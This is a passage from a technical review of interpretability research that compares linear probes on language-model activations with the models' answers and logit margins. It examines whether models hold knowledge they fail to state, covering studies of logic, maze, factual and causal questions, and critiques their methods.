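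Such biases have been known for years. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that models prompted with a few examples favour labels that appear often in the prompt, appear near its end, or are common words. It proposed measuring the bias with a content-free input and then correcting for it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others towards no. *RBCorr* (2026) corrected response bias using 100 calibration examples, which was especially effective for smaller models. On the logic task, however, correction with a content-free input reached only 55.9%, because different placeholders gave estimates of the bias two standard deviations apart. The bias depended on the model being given a real argument.

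Prompting alone can produce much the same repair. When Villuri and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompt, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES 564 times and NO 556 times and scored 81.4%. This test used 1,120 trials because the examples came from two of the structures. The researchers also measured the margins with and without the examples on the same trials.

| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
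| Margin AUC | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Average margin, in standard deviations from the cut-off | 4.64 | 0.01 |
| Trials with a positive margin | 100% | 52.2% |

The examples mostly lowered the model's margins until these were centred on the cut-off. Without the margins, one might mistake this shift for the model having learned some logic. The examples also reordered the trials somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two sets of margins, but the new order was hardly more accurate.

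Letting the model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's. No cut-off on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added computation. The probe's score therefore doesn't prove that the model had computed the verdict before it reasoned, although it shows that a linear classifier could read one.

The 0.6B model was biased before it was trained to follow instructions. Its margins were already centred 2.6 standard deviations above zero, with an AUC of 0.91, while those of the 4B version were almost perfectly centred. Post-training can still affect how a model uses the base rate, which is how common each answer is. In *Represented but misread*, base models adjusted too little when told the base rate, while the post-trained versions of two of them adjusted more than the benchmark for a correct response.

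### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the printed answers, the margin and the probe together to distinguish three reasons for a poor score.

| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | What recovers the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks about as well | A better cut-off |
| Concealed | Ranks poorly | Ranks much better | Access to activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing these methods can read |

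"Concealed" here describes where the information is and implies no intent to hide it. "Absent" is shorthand for what Villuri and colleagues call "undetected", since a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. The diagnoses can overlap. Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated, but the probe still scored 0.076 higher than the margin, and none of 2,000 random resamplings of the data reversed that order.

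#### The gap in larger models

The probe's advantage was much smaller in larger models from the same family.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free-form answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin (95% interval) | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

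The 8B model's free-form answers scored lower than the 4B model's for an unrelated reason. In 113 cases it wrote neither YES nor NO, which counted as an error. Reading the margin avoids this problem. An evaluator who read only the text would have concluded that the larger model was worse at logic.

The gap had to shrink somewhat as both scores approached 1. It shrank less as a share of the margin's errors. At 0.6B, the margin ranked 11.3% of pairs wrongly and the probe 3.6%, a reduction of about two thirds. At 8B, the figures were 2.0% and 1.1%, a reduction of nearly half.

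The 4B model answered 82 trials wrongly, and the probe, which had access to the model's activations, was right on 52 of them (63.4%). But the probe's overall accuracy of 95.0% implies about 60 errors, so it must also have been wrong on roughly 30 trials that the model got right. Its remaining advantage was therefore a net gain of about 22 trials.

None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and all the tasks were synthetic and in English, so the trend provides little evidence about much larger models or questions with less clear-cut answers. Villuri and colleagues also did not intervene on activations. This matters less for the margin, which directly determines the choice between YES and NO, so any information in it already affects the answer's probability. But an experiment such as patching would be needed to show that the model uses the extra information that only the probe detects.

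#### Evidence for deeper concealment

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) found larger gaps in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the first probe was 21.3 percentage points more accurate than the model, which scored 58.8%. On science and mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark, the probe was only 0.2 points more accurate. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular in later layers. Park and colleagues improved the model's answers by editing its activations to align the probes' predictions.

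A nearly perpendicular angle between two directions does not by itself show that information is failing to reach the output. In Qwen3-0.6B, the output direction for YES over NO was about 79 degrees from the average difference between valid and invalid activations, but it still separated the two groups 75% as well as the probe's direction did. In the 4B model, the angle was about 75 degrees, and the output direction separated the groups as well as the probe's did. Separation depends on the distance between the groups relative to their spread, so a direction that captures only a small part of that distance can still work well if activations vary little along it.

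Some of the gap that Park and colleagues found may also reflect a bias towards certain options. On BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, about half the questions call for the answer "undetermined", but Llama-3.1-8B chose it only 13% to 27% of the time. Raising that option's score by a constant could correct part of such a bias without changing the activations.

The comparison between probes and answers is also uneven, because a probe learns from labelled examples and the model is usually given none. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) made this point about factual questions in *Cognitive Dissonance* and traced much of the probes' advantage to better-calibrated probabilities. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled questions, its answers beat the probe on two of three datasets. Using labelled examples to fit a cut-off for the model's own scores reduces this imbalance, so those scores are a fairer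 baseline than its printed answers.

#### A maze with little to find

To check that their method did not always find hidden knowledge, Villuri and colleagues also tried a maze task whose wrong candidates contained no surface clues. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On mazes requiring four to six steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, and they classified the verdict as undetected. On mazes of two or three steps, which the model could partly solve, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

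The AUC of 0.581 on the harder mazes probably indicates a faint signal, since chance would rarely produce an AUC above 0.53 if the 1,600 trials were balanced and independent. This signal is clearly weaker than the one the probe found in the logic task, even though the model's printed answers were identical. The gap of 0.118 on the easier mazes is larger than the gap on the logic task, so concealment may be greatest where a model has only partly worked out the answer.

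In a 1.7B model, the maze results looked more like a threshold error. The model answered 52.5% of the trials correctly, but its margin AUC was 0.799, and a fitted cut-off raised its accuracy to 70.9%.

### Labels that reverse the ranking

Moving the cut-off helps only if higher margins correspond to the right answer. Villuri and colleagues replaced meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols in the 30 remaining combinations of model and prompt. They told the model to answer "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" if they did not. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin AUC fell to 0.03, and the model gave the invalid conclusion the higher score for "supported" in 97% of pairs.

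Changing the cut-off cannot fix this, because any cut-off puts mostly invalid conclusions on the "supported" side. The best cut-off gives every conclusion the same answer, so calibrated accuracy was about 50%. Yet an AUC this far below chance requires the model to distinguish valid from invalid conclusions. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model reached the right verdicts but attached them to the wrong symbols. An evaluator who looked only at calibrated accuracy would miss this, which is obvious from the AUC.

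Recalibration can also fail when the ranking is not reversed. Ding and Zhang report that Platt scaling left the wrong answers on causal questions largely uncorrected, though they describe the fit itself as degenerate.

### Removing the premises

A probe could separate many of the valid conclusions from the invalid ones without using logic. "Temperatures drop everywhere" sounds less plausible than "temperatures drop at the airport", whatever the premises are. The edits also change the wording in ways a probe can detect. If negation often makes a conclusion invalid, a probe can do well by detecting "not", much as contrast-consistent search did.

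Villuri and colleagues measured this by training one probe on activations from prompts that contained only the conclusion, and another on activations from prompts that paired the conclusion with the premises of a different argument.

| Input to the model | Probe AUC, all edits |
|---|---|
| Conclusion with its own premises | 0.962 |
| Conclusion with another argument's premises | 0.828 |
| Conclusion alone | 0.817 |

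Much of the probe's success therefore came from the conclusion itself. For negations, the probe reached an AUC of 0.933 from the conclusion alone. For edits that swapped roles, where the invalid sentence was grammatical and used the same words, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. This difference of 0.32 is the best evidence that the model checks the conclusion against the premises. In the mazes, the candidate answer alone gave an AUC of exactly 0.500, as intended.

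The AUC of 0.964 therefore reflects judgments of both validity and plausibility. The margin may do the same, because a model may also favour YES for sentences that sound right. Moving the cut-off makes better use of whichever judgment the margin contains, but it doesn't turn a judgment of plausibility into one of validity.

### When the model writes its own conclusion

Many studies of hidden knowledge instead let a model write an answer, label it right or wrong, and train a probe to predict the label from the model's activations. Villuri and colleagues tried this on the same logic problems and found no evidence that activations improved the prediction beyond what the visible text allowed.

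The researchers compared the probes with a baseline that used ten surface features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. Two strong language models labelled the answers for correctness and agreed at least 99% of the time. For the 4B model, under a strict standard, the surface features predicted the label on new structures with an AUC of 0.947, against 0.818 for the probe. Under a more lenient standard, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837. Combining the probe with the surface features did not improve the predictions. The surface features worked well because these models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader can recognise as incomplete without examining activations.

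The probes looked better when Villuri and colleagues used a simpler labelling method, which counted an answer as correct if it contained enough of the expected keywords. With these labels, the probes reached 0.856 and the surface features 0.870. Keyword matching depends partly on an answer's length and wording, so anything that encodes those properties will predict the label. The method was also too lenient, rating 15.7% of answers as correct when only 5.5% met the judges' strict standard.

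*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found the same two problems in methods for detecting hallucinations, meaning fluent but false answers. Simple measures based on answer length rivalled or beat more elaborate detectors, and labels based on word overlap with a reference answer inflated some results. On one dataset, EigenScore, which compares a model's activations across several answers to the same question, had an AUC of 0.873 for Mistral-7B with overlap labels, but 0.669 when a language model judged correctness.

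Reading activations before the model starts writing prevents a probe from using surface features of the answer, but the difficulty of the question can still predict the label. In the logic problems, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than any probe applied at that point. A probe may therefore detect that a question is hard without detecting anything specific to the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by training classifiers on different models' representations of a question. On standard evaluations, a model's own activations predicted whether it would answer correctly no better than another model's did.

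A model's activations may contain information beyond its text when it writes freely, but this design can't detect it, because the text offers a simpler explanation for a probe's success. Qwen3-0.6B's constant YES was useful because it contained no information about validity, so a probe could not have taken the verdict from the printed answer.

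## Facts a model ranks correctly but does not produce

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so its probes could not succeed merely by detecting which questions were hard. The probes ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the models' output probabilities did. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

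### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a way of scoring answers. Let A be the set of right answers to a question q, including different wordings, and W the set of plausible wrong answers of the same type, such as other companies. If S(q, a) is the score of answer a, then

K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w), for a in A and w in W) / (|A| × |W|).

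A model has full knowledge of the answer, according to S, if K = 1. The definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used one wording per question to save computation. K resembles an AUC calculated separately for each question. An ordinary AUC pools answers to different questions, so a probe can raise it by giving high scores to all answers to easy questions.

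One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B usually answered "BMW". Two candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Candidate | Probability | Length-adjusted probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
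| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Three of these scores are external, meaning they use only output probabilities. The plain probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. By this score, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" higher than none, so K is 3/8. The length-adjusted version takes the geometric mean over tokens instead, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. For P(True), the researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability that it chooses "correct" over "incorrect". The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counts as a failure. The internal score comes from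 a linear probe on the model's activations after it has read the question and the candidate answer.

The probe gets a perfect K here even though all its scores are below 0.5, the usual cut-off for a true/false classifier, which would lead it to reject every candidate. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a misplaced cut-off like the one that made Qwen3-0.6B always answer YES cannot explain a difference in K.

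### What the probe adds to the output scores

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions, which asked whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which label represented a musician. Each question has one right answer and too many possible answers for guessing to work well. For every question, the researchers collected the model's default answer and 1,000 random samples. They added the true answer when it was missing, which happened for 64% of questions. Another language model graded the answers and was more than 99% accurate in a manual check.

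The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. They paired each right answer with a wrong one, sampled at a setting that makes unlikely answers more common. Training on the model's ordinary successes and failures could have taught the probe to recognise questions the model can answer, instead of right answers.

The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores in every combination of model and question type. Its average relative advantage over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so these models can recognise some facts that they are unlikely to produce, and researchers can find those facts without access to activations.

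It is less certain that the remaining 40% requires activations. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as hidden only if an internal score beats every possible external one. They tested three external scores and trained none of them on labelled examples, although they trained the probe on 2,000. P(True) also reduces the output to a single number, while the logits contain much more information.

Fedzechkina and colleagues asked models yes/no questions about images and measured how well classifiers could recover details of the scene from the models. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the size and material of the object in question and the number of other objects.

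| Input to the classifier | Size | Material | Average error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Activations, best layer | 89% | 84% | 0.60 |
| Yes and No logits | 56% | 50% | 1.78 |
| About 70 top logits | 81% | 71% | 1.27 |
| About 550 top logits | 87% | 82% | 0.84 |
| The same 550, with only 20 visible per response | 67% | 61% | 1.55 |

The bottom row simulates services that reveal only the 20 most likely tokens. The researchers replaced all the other logits with the lowest visible one, which removed much of the information.

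These details were visible in the image, whereas a model has to recall from its training who made a bus. If recalled facts leave similar traces in the logits, a classifier trained on several hundred of them could close part of the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, but neither study tested this. The 40% is therefore best read as the probe's advantage over three common scores, and its advantage over the best possible external score may be smaller.

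### Right answers missing from 1,000 samples

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of questions every answer was wrong. They then added the true answer to the candidates and checked where the probe ranked it. In 7.2% of questions, the results met their strictest conditions: the model never produced a correct answer in any wording and gave the true answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples 95% of the time, so most of these true answers probably had a lower probability than that.

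Chance could explain some perfect rankings when a question has few candidate answers. In the Volvo example, a random ordering would put both right answers above all four wrong ones one time in 15. But most questions had far more candidates. Judging by the grading figures, questions about marriage had an average of more than 200 distinct answers each, so a random ordering would rarely put the right spouse first.

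The wording of the answers is harder to rule out as an explanation. In training, the right answers exactly matched names in the researchers' database, and the true answers they added to the test came from the same database, so the probe might have learned to favour answers in that style. In the logic problems, Villuri and colleagues found that surface features of an answer predicted its correctness at least as well as probes did. A classifier trained only on the text of the questions and candidate answers would show whether something similar happened here.

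Using the probe to choose among sampled answers improved accuracy only slightly. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the sample with the highest total probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the true answer to the candidates, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time. Most of the potential improvement therefore depends on having the right answer among the candidates, and the probe cannot add it.

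Reasoning may help a model produce facts that it ranks correctly but never gives as immediate answers. Gekhman and colleagues told the models to reply with only the name, so all 1,000 attempts were immediate answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used behavioural tests on 13 models to separate the facts each model had stored from those it could recall. It found that the strongest models had stored nearly all the facts tested, and that their errors came mainly from failing to recall them. Letting models think before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not state directly. Someone who sees only a model's text may therefore still be able to obtain a fact that never appears in its immediate answers.

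### Probing the words that contain the answer

A chat model seldom replies with only a name. It might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and continue for several sentences. Earlier probes usually read activations at the last token of the response or of the question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) instead read them at the exact answer tokens, the part that determines whether the response is correct ("Hartford" in this example). They used a language model to find these tokens, then trained linear probes to predict whether the response was right.

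The table gives the AUCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, arithmetic word problems, and WinoBias, which tests whether a model correctly identifies whom a pronoun refers to in sentences involving gender stereotypes.

| Method | Trivia | WinoBias | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best output score in the main comparison | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
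| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe at the wrong token would have done no better than the output scores on trivia, and only slightly better on arithmetic. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe at the exact answer had a smaller advantage over the output scores. It scored 0.83 on trivia and 0.95 on arithmetic, compared with 0.79 and 0.89 for the best output score.

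These probes did not transfer well. Orgad and colleagues trained them on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat an output score that needed no training, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. The researchers also counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7, to allow for signals that reverse between datasets, which raised the probes' scores. Probes transferred well mainly between tasks requiring similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of uniformity, this is weak evidence for a single representation of what the model takes to be true.

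The probes may also be detecting uncertainty. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each trivia question and trained further probes to predict the pattern of answers. Across four models, these probes identified questions that drew many different answers with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where the model repeated the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.67. These persistent errors, which are the most likely to conceal a known answer, were among the hardest to detect.

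#### Choosing the rarer answer

Orgad and colleagues also used their correctness probe to choose among the 30 responses. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe selected the correct answer, Blaenavon.

This model usually gave the same wrong answer to some trivia questions but answered them correctly at least once. On these questions, the probe chose a right answer 53% of the time, compared with 11% for the model's default answer and 15% for a randomly chosen response. Choosing the most common answer always failed because the researchers had selected questions on which that answer was wrong.

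The probe had some information about which answer was right. It was right 53% of the time on questions the model usually answered incorrectly, and 89% of the time on those it usually answered correctly. The 53% is less impressive if there are few distinct answers, because with only two, as in the Welsh example, choosing at random would be right half the time. But if a rule chose the more common of two answers a fixed share of the time, its success rates on the two kinds of question would add up to 100%, whereas the probe's add up to 142%.

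Across all trivia questions, the probe raised this model's accuracy from 63% to 71%, while choosing the most common answer gave 67%. For the base version of Mistral-7B, which had no instruction training, the probe scored 62%, slightly below the model's default answers. The probe corrected some persistent errors but also rejected correct answers.

### Comparing a model with its peers

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, distinguish two kinds of information that could predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Any capable reader of the question can notice public information, such as how obscure a person is. Private, or privileged, information is specific to the model, such as whether it has retrieved the fact. They trained probes on several models' activations to predict whether one of them, the target, would answer correctly. If the target's own activations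 contain private information, probes trained on them should predict best.

The target models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and the questions came from three factual datasets and two mathematics datasets. On the full datasets, a model's own activations had no general advantage over another model's in predicting its success. Gemma's activations were often the best predictor of the other models' success as well as its own.

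This result is ambiguous because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe that perfectly detected whether Gemma knew a fact would therefore be right about Llama's success on about 80% of factual questions, without any access to Llama. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They still trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on the disagreements could have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result.

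On factual questions, the target's own activations now gave significantly better predictions than other models' activations for all three models on all three datasets. The advantage was close to zero in early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, which would fit a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact. Mathematics showed no advantage, and on one dataset other models' activations usually did better. That dataset had only 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of models, so its results are less certain.

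The factual advantage was small. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, to the competing sources, the average gain across layers was 0.015 to 0.034 AUC for the original three targets, and seven of the nine gains remained significant. They also expressed each gain as a share of the distance to a perfect score. Together, the two figures imply that the target's own probe had an AUC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on the full sets. Another model's activations could therefore also supply most of the information that made these probes successful.

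The test also puts the competing models at a disadvantage. A probe that detects whether Gemma knows a fact will be wrong about Llama on every question where only one of the two models knows the answer. Some of the gap may come from this disadvantage rather than from useful information in Llama's activations. The gap would still show that activations contain something specific to each model, but it could overstate how much a model's own activations help.

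These probes read only the question, so they can predict whether a model will answer correctly but not which answer is correct. Their results don't show whether the rankings in *Inside-Out* depend on private information. Even if another model's activations ranked the candidates equally well, the first model could still have the knowledge, because both could have learned it from the same encyclopedia. Private information matters more for the claim that a model assesses its own knowledge.

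### Confidence and answers from the same components

A model could assess its knowledge through the same process that produces its answers, or through a separate one. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer's activation at the end of the question to predict the share of correct answers. They call the probe's output P(IK), the probability that "I know".

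They then used a form of activation patching, which they call both causal tracing and path patching. They blanked out the subject of a question, such as "Prince Edward Island" in a question about its official language, and restored the original activations at one place at a time. Each time, they measured m, the model's probability of starting the right answer, and p, the probe's output. If m and p depend on the same components, each patch should have the same restoration score for both.

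Suppose blanking the subject lowers m from 0.8 to 0.2 and p from 0.7 to 0.3. If restoring one activation recovers half the loss in p, raising it to 0.5, it should also recover half the loss in m, raising it to 0.5.

In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in m across locations. The researchers also removed whole attention or MLP layers one at a time. The size of the change in the probe's output predicted the loss of accuracy less well, explaining a median of 33% of the variation. The prediction was still significantly better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. Teplica and colleagues conclude that the components were "largely, albeit not entirely, the same".

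The design made some overlap likely, because the probe reads the same final activation that the model uses to choose its first answer token. Removing a layer can also damage a model's general language ability, which would affect both measures. The exceptions show that confidence and correctness do not always change together. When the model was asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" made the model less likely to answer "Google" than when the whole subject was blank, but increased the probe's confidence.

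The patching analysis excluded questions on which the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less, because there was too little correct behaviour to trace. This leaves out confident errors, such as one model's answer about which instrument the jazz musician Terence Blanchard plays. Teplica and colleagues suggest that in some of these cases the probe may follow the components that produce the wrong answer. High confidence would then indicate that the model had settled on an answer, but not whether it also held the right one.

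## Causal questions on which the hidden state and the answer disagree

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang applied a probe, an erasure, a steering test and a patch to questions from CLadder, a benchmark of short stories that each end in a yes/no question about cause and effect. The main test uses 80 questions whose stories contradict everyday knowledge, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe at the last token of the prompt was right at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own Yes/No answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B showed much the same gap before instruction training.

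Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer the story supports but rely on common sense when they reply. Both claims need checking.

### Do the answers follow common sense?

A model that answered from common knowledge instead of the stories would do badly on these 80 questions and well on questions whose stories agree with common knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B did about equally badly on both, scoring 50.0% on the first kind and 53.7% on the second. Other models hardly varied their answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered Yes to all 80 questions and scored 47.5%, the share of questions whose right answer is Yes. The 72B model answered Yes 92.5% of the time.

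Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic problem mostly because the cut-off between YES and NO was misplaced. The AUC of the logit margin would show whether the same is true on the causal questions, but Ding and Zhang report only accuracies. They also applied the model's output layer to intermediate activations and got a balanced accuracy of 50% to 58%, but this too measures only the choice between Yes and No, and not how well the logit margin ranks the questions.

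Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use a small example to show that comparing a probe only with the model's answer can miss information in the logits. Suppose the correct class Z is 0 or 1, and the model's logits for classes 0 and 1 are 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is always negative, so the model always chooses class 0. A probe on the activations could be right on every error, but so could a classifier that reads the second logit. Ravulapalli and Chadha then compared both kinds of classifier on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model that had to recall which word a prompt had paired with a name. On 193 questions the model got wrong, a classifier trained on the final activation was right 14.0% of the time, and one trained on the logits of the 25 candidate words was right 18.1% of the time.

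There is better evidence that familiar content sways answers to causal questions. *Caliper* (2026) changed the words in CLadder questions while preserving their causal structure. Accuracy fell, especially for stories about which people have strong expectations, but not for stories that were already nonsensical. The drop also appeared in four models with 70 to 671 billion parameters.

### What the probe learned to tell apart

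Ding and Zhang paired each question, such as whether A causes B, with its reverse, whether B causes A. They trained the probe on 80 such pairs from stories that agree with common sense, then tested it on stories that contradict it. The probe was right at least 91.9% of the time at layers 8 and 16 in every model, so their choice of layer doesn't explain the result.

However, the probe and the models were scored on different sets of questions. The models' accuracy covers only the 80 original questions. The probe's score must also include the reversed questions, because 96.9% corresponds to 155 out of 160, and no whole number out of 80 gives that figure.

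The labels may differ too. The models had to answer Yes or No, whereas the appendix describes a "direction probe" trained on forward and reversed questions. If its label was only forward or reversed, the probe could succeed by detecting whether the question names the two events in the same order as the story, without using what the story stipulates. In the smoking example, the direction is from smoking to cancer whether smoking causes cancer or prevents it, so the direction alone leaves out the part of the story that contradicts common sense.

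Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with question format. Their control for an overpowered probe does not remove this problem. They assigned random labels to types of cause and effect, and probes trained on those labels scored 30 to 36 points lower than probes trained on the real labels. But a question and its reversal always shared a random label, so a probe that detected only reversal would score poorly on the random labels and still score well on the real ones.

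The probe also transferred poorly. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on CLadder's commonsense questions reached 98.8% on questions of the same kind by layer 4 of 28. On CounterBench, which uses made-up words, the same kind of probe scored 65% and 70% on two sets of questions at layer 8, the layer used for this model's main result. It reached 84% and 91% at layer 24, but Ding and Zhang picked that layer after seeing the transfer scores. They also rewrote the 80 contradictory questions in five ways. Probes tested on the phrasing they were trained on scored at least 96%, but probes tested on a different phrasing averaged 67%, and several were at chance.

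To reduce the confound, they wrote six families of 24 items that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. They base their claim about the probe on these items, all of which Qwen2.5-14B's probe classified correctly. But the model also answered them all correctly, saying Yes to the 48 items with a direct cause and No to the other 96, so the probe and the answers did not disagree. When they left two of the families out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, although the model still answered every item correctly. One result does fit their account. With terser wording, Mistral-7B wrongly said Yes to every correlation-only item, while its probe classified those items correctly.

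### Erasing, shifting and replacing

All the interventions changed the activation at the last token in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B. Erasing and shifting used the single direction along which activations for forward and reversed questions differ most. Ding and Zhang computed this direction from the commonsense pairs, independently of the probe's weights.

| Intervention | Measure | Result | With a random direction or donor |
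|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the direction | Difference in output between paired questions (30 pairs) | Fell by 96.3% | Rose by 0.7% |
| Shift the direction | Accuracy (80 questions) | 50.0% to 51.2% | No change |
| Replace the whole activation | Wrong answers corrected (of 42) | 24 (57%) | 13 (31%) |

The first measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> log(p<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>),

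where p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are the probabilities of token i after a question and after its reversal. It is zero when the two distributions match. Erasing the direction cut it from 0.172 to about 0.006, so the direction clearly affects the output. But D would also be near zero if the model said Yes to both questions, and Ding and Zhang don't report accuracy after the erasure. They also measured D on commonsense pairs, not on the 80 questions that produced the gap.

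A large drop was likely because the direction is by construction the main difference between the paired activations, and layer 27 is the model's last block. Little computation remains after it, so removing that difference should make the outputs similar. Ding and Zhang also tried LEACE, which removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the label, and D fell by only 21.6%. They treat this as a control that supports the importance of their own direction, but it also suggests that most of the difference in output does not depend on the information a linear probe uses.

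For the shift, Ding and Zhang first set every activation's value along the direction to 26.25, the average for commonsense questions, instead of 24.09. They then set it to 33.83, two standard deviations above that average. Accuracy is a poor measure of the effect, because pushing every answer towards Yes would correct some answers and spoil others. The share of Yes answers is more informative, and it hardly moved either, rising from 67.5% to 68.8% and then 71.3%. Ding and Zhang caution that 80 questions are too few to rule out accuracy changes of less than about ten points.

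The erasure is a much larger change than the shift, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether the direction matters. Erasure sets a typical commonsense value of 26.25 to zero, a change of almost seven standard deviations that probably takes the activation well outside its normal range. Within that range, the direction had little effect on the answer.

### Whose answer did the patch supply?

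For the full replacement, Ding and Zhang used 42 contradictory questions that the model had answered wrongly. They took the donor activations from commonsense questions that it had answered correctly, nearly always with the same type of causal graph. They conclude that the donor's activation contains enough information to correct more than half of the errors.

However, fully replacing the hidden state after the last block makes the model print whatever it printed for the donor, regardless of the story about smoking. If the right answer to the smoking question is Yes, the patch appears to succeed when the donor's right answer is Yes and to fail when it is No.

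The 57% (24 of 42 pairs) therefore measures how often the donor and recipient had the same correct answer, which matching on the causal graph does not guarantee. If the two possible answers were equally common and the donor's were unrelated to the recipient's, about 21 pairs would agree, and 24 is well within chance variation.

The lower rate for random donors has a similar explanation. Judging by the model's published answer rates on the 80 questions, about 29 of its 40 errors were a Yes that should have been No. Random donors were not chosen for having been answered correctly, and the model says Yes to roughly two thirds of questions, so a random donor would usually supply another Yes.

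Using donors whose correct answer was the opposite of the recipient's would have exposed the problem, because every patch at the last block would then have failed. A patch can show what the recipient run had computed only if it is made earlier in the model and uses donors for which copying an answer and recomputing it give different results.

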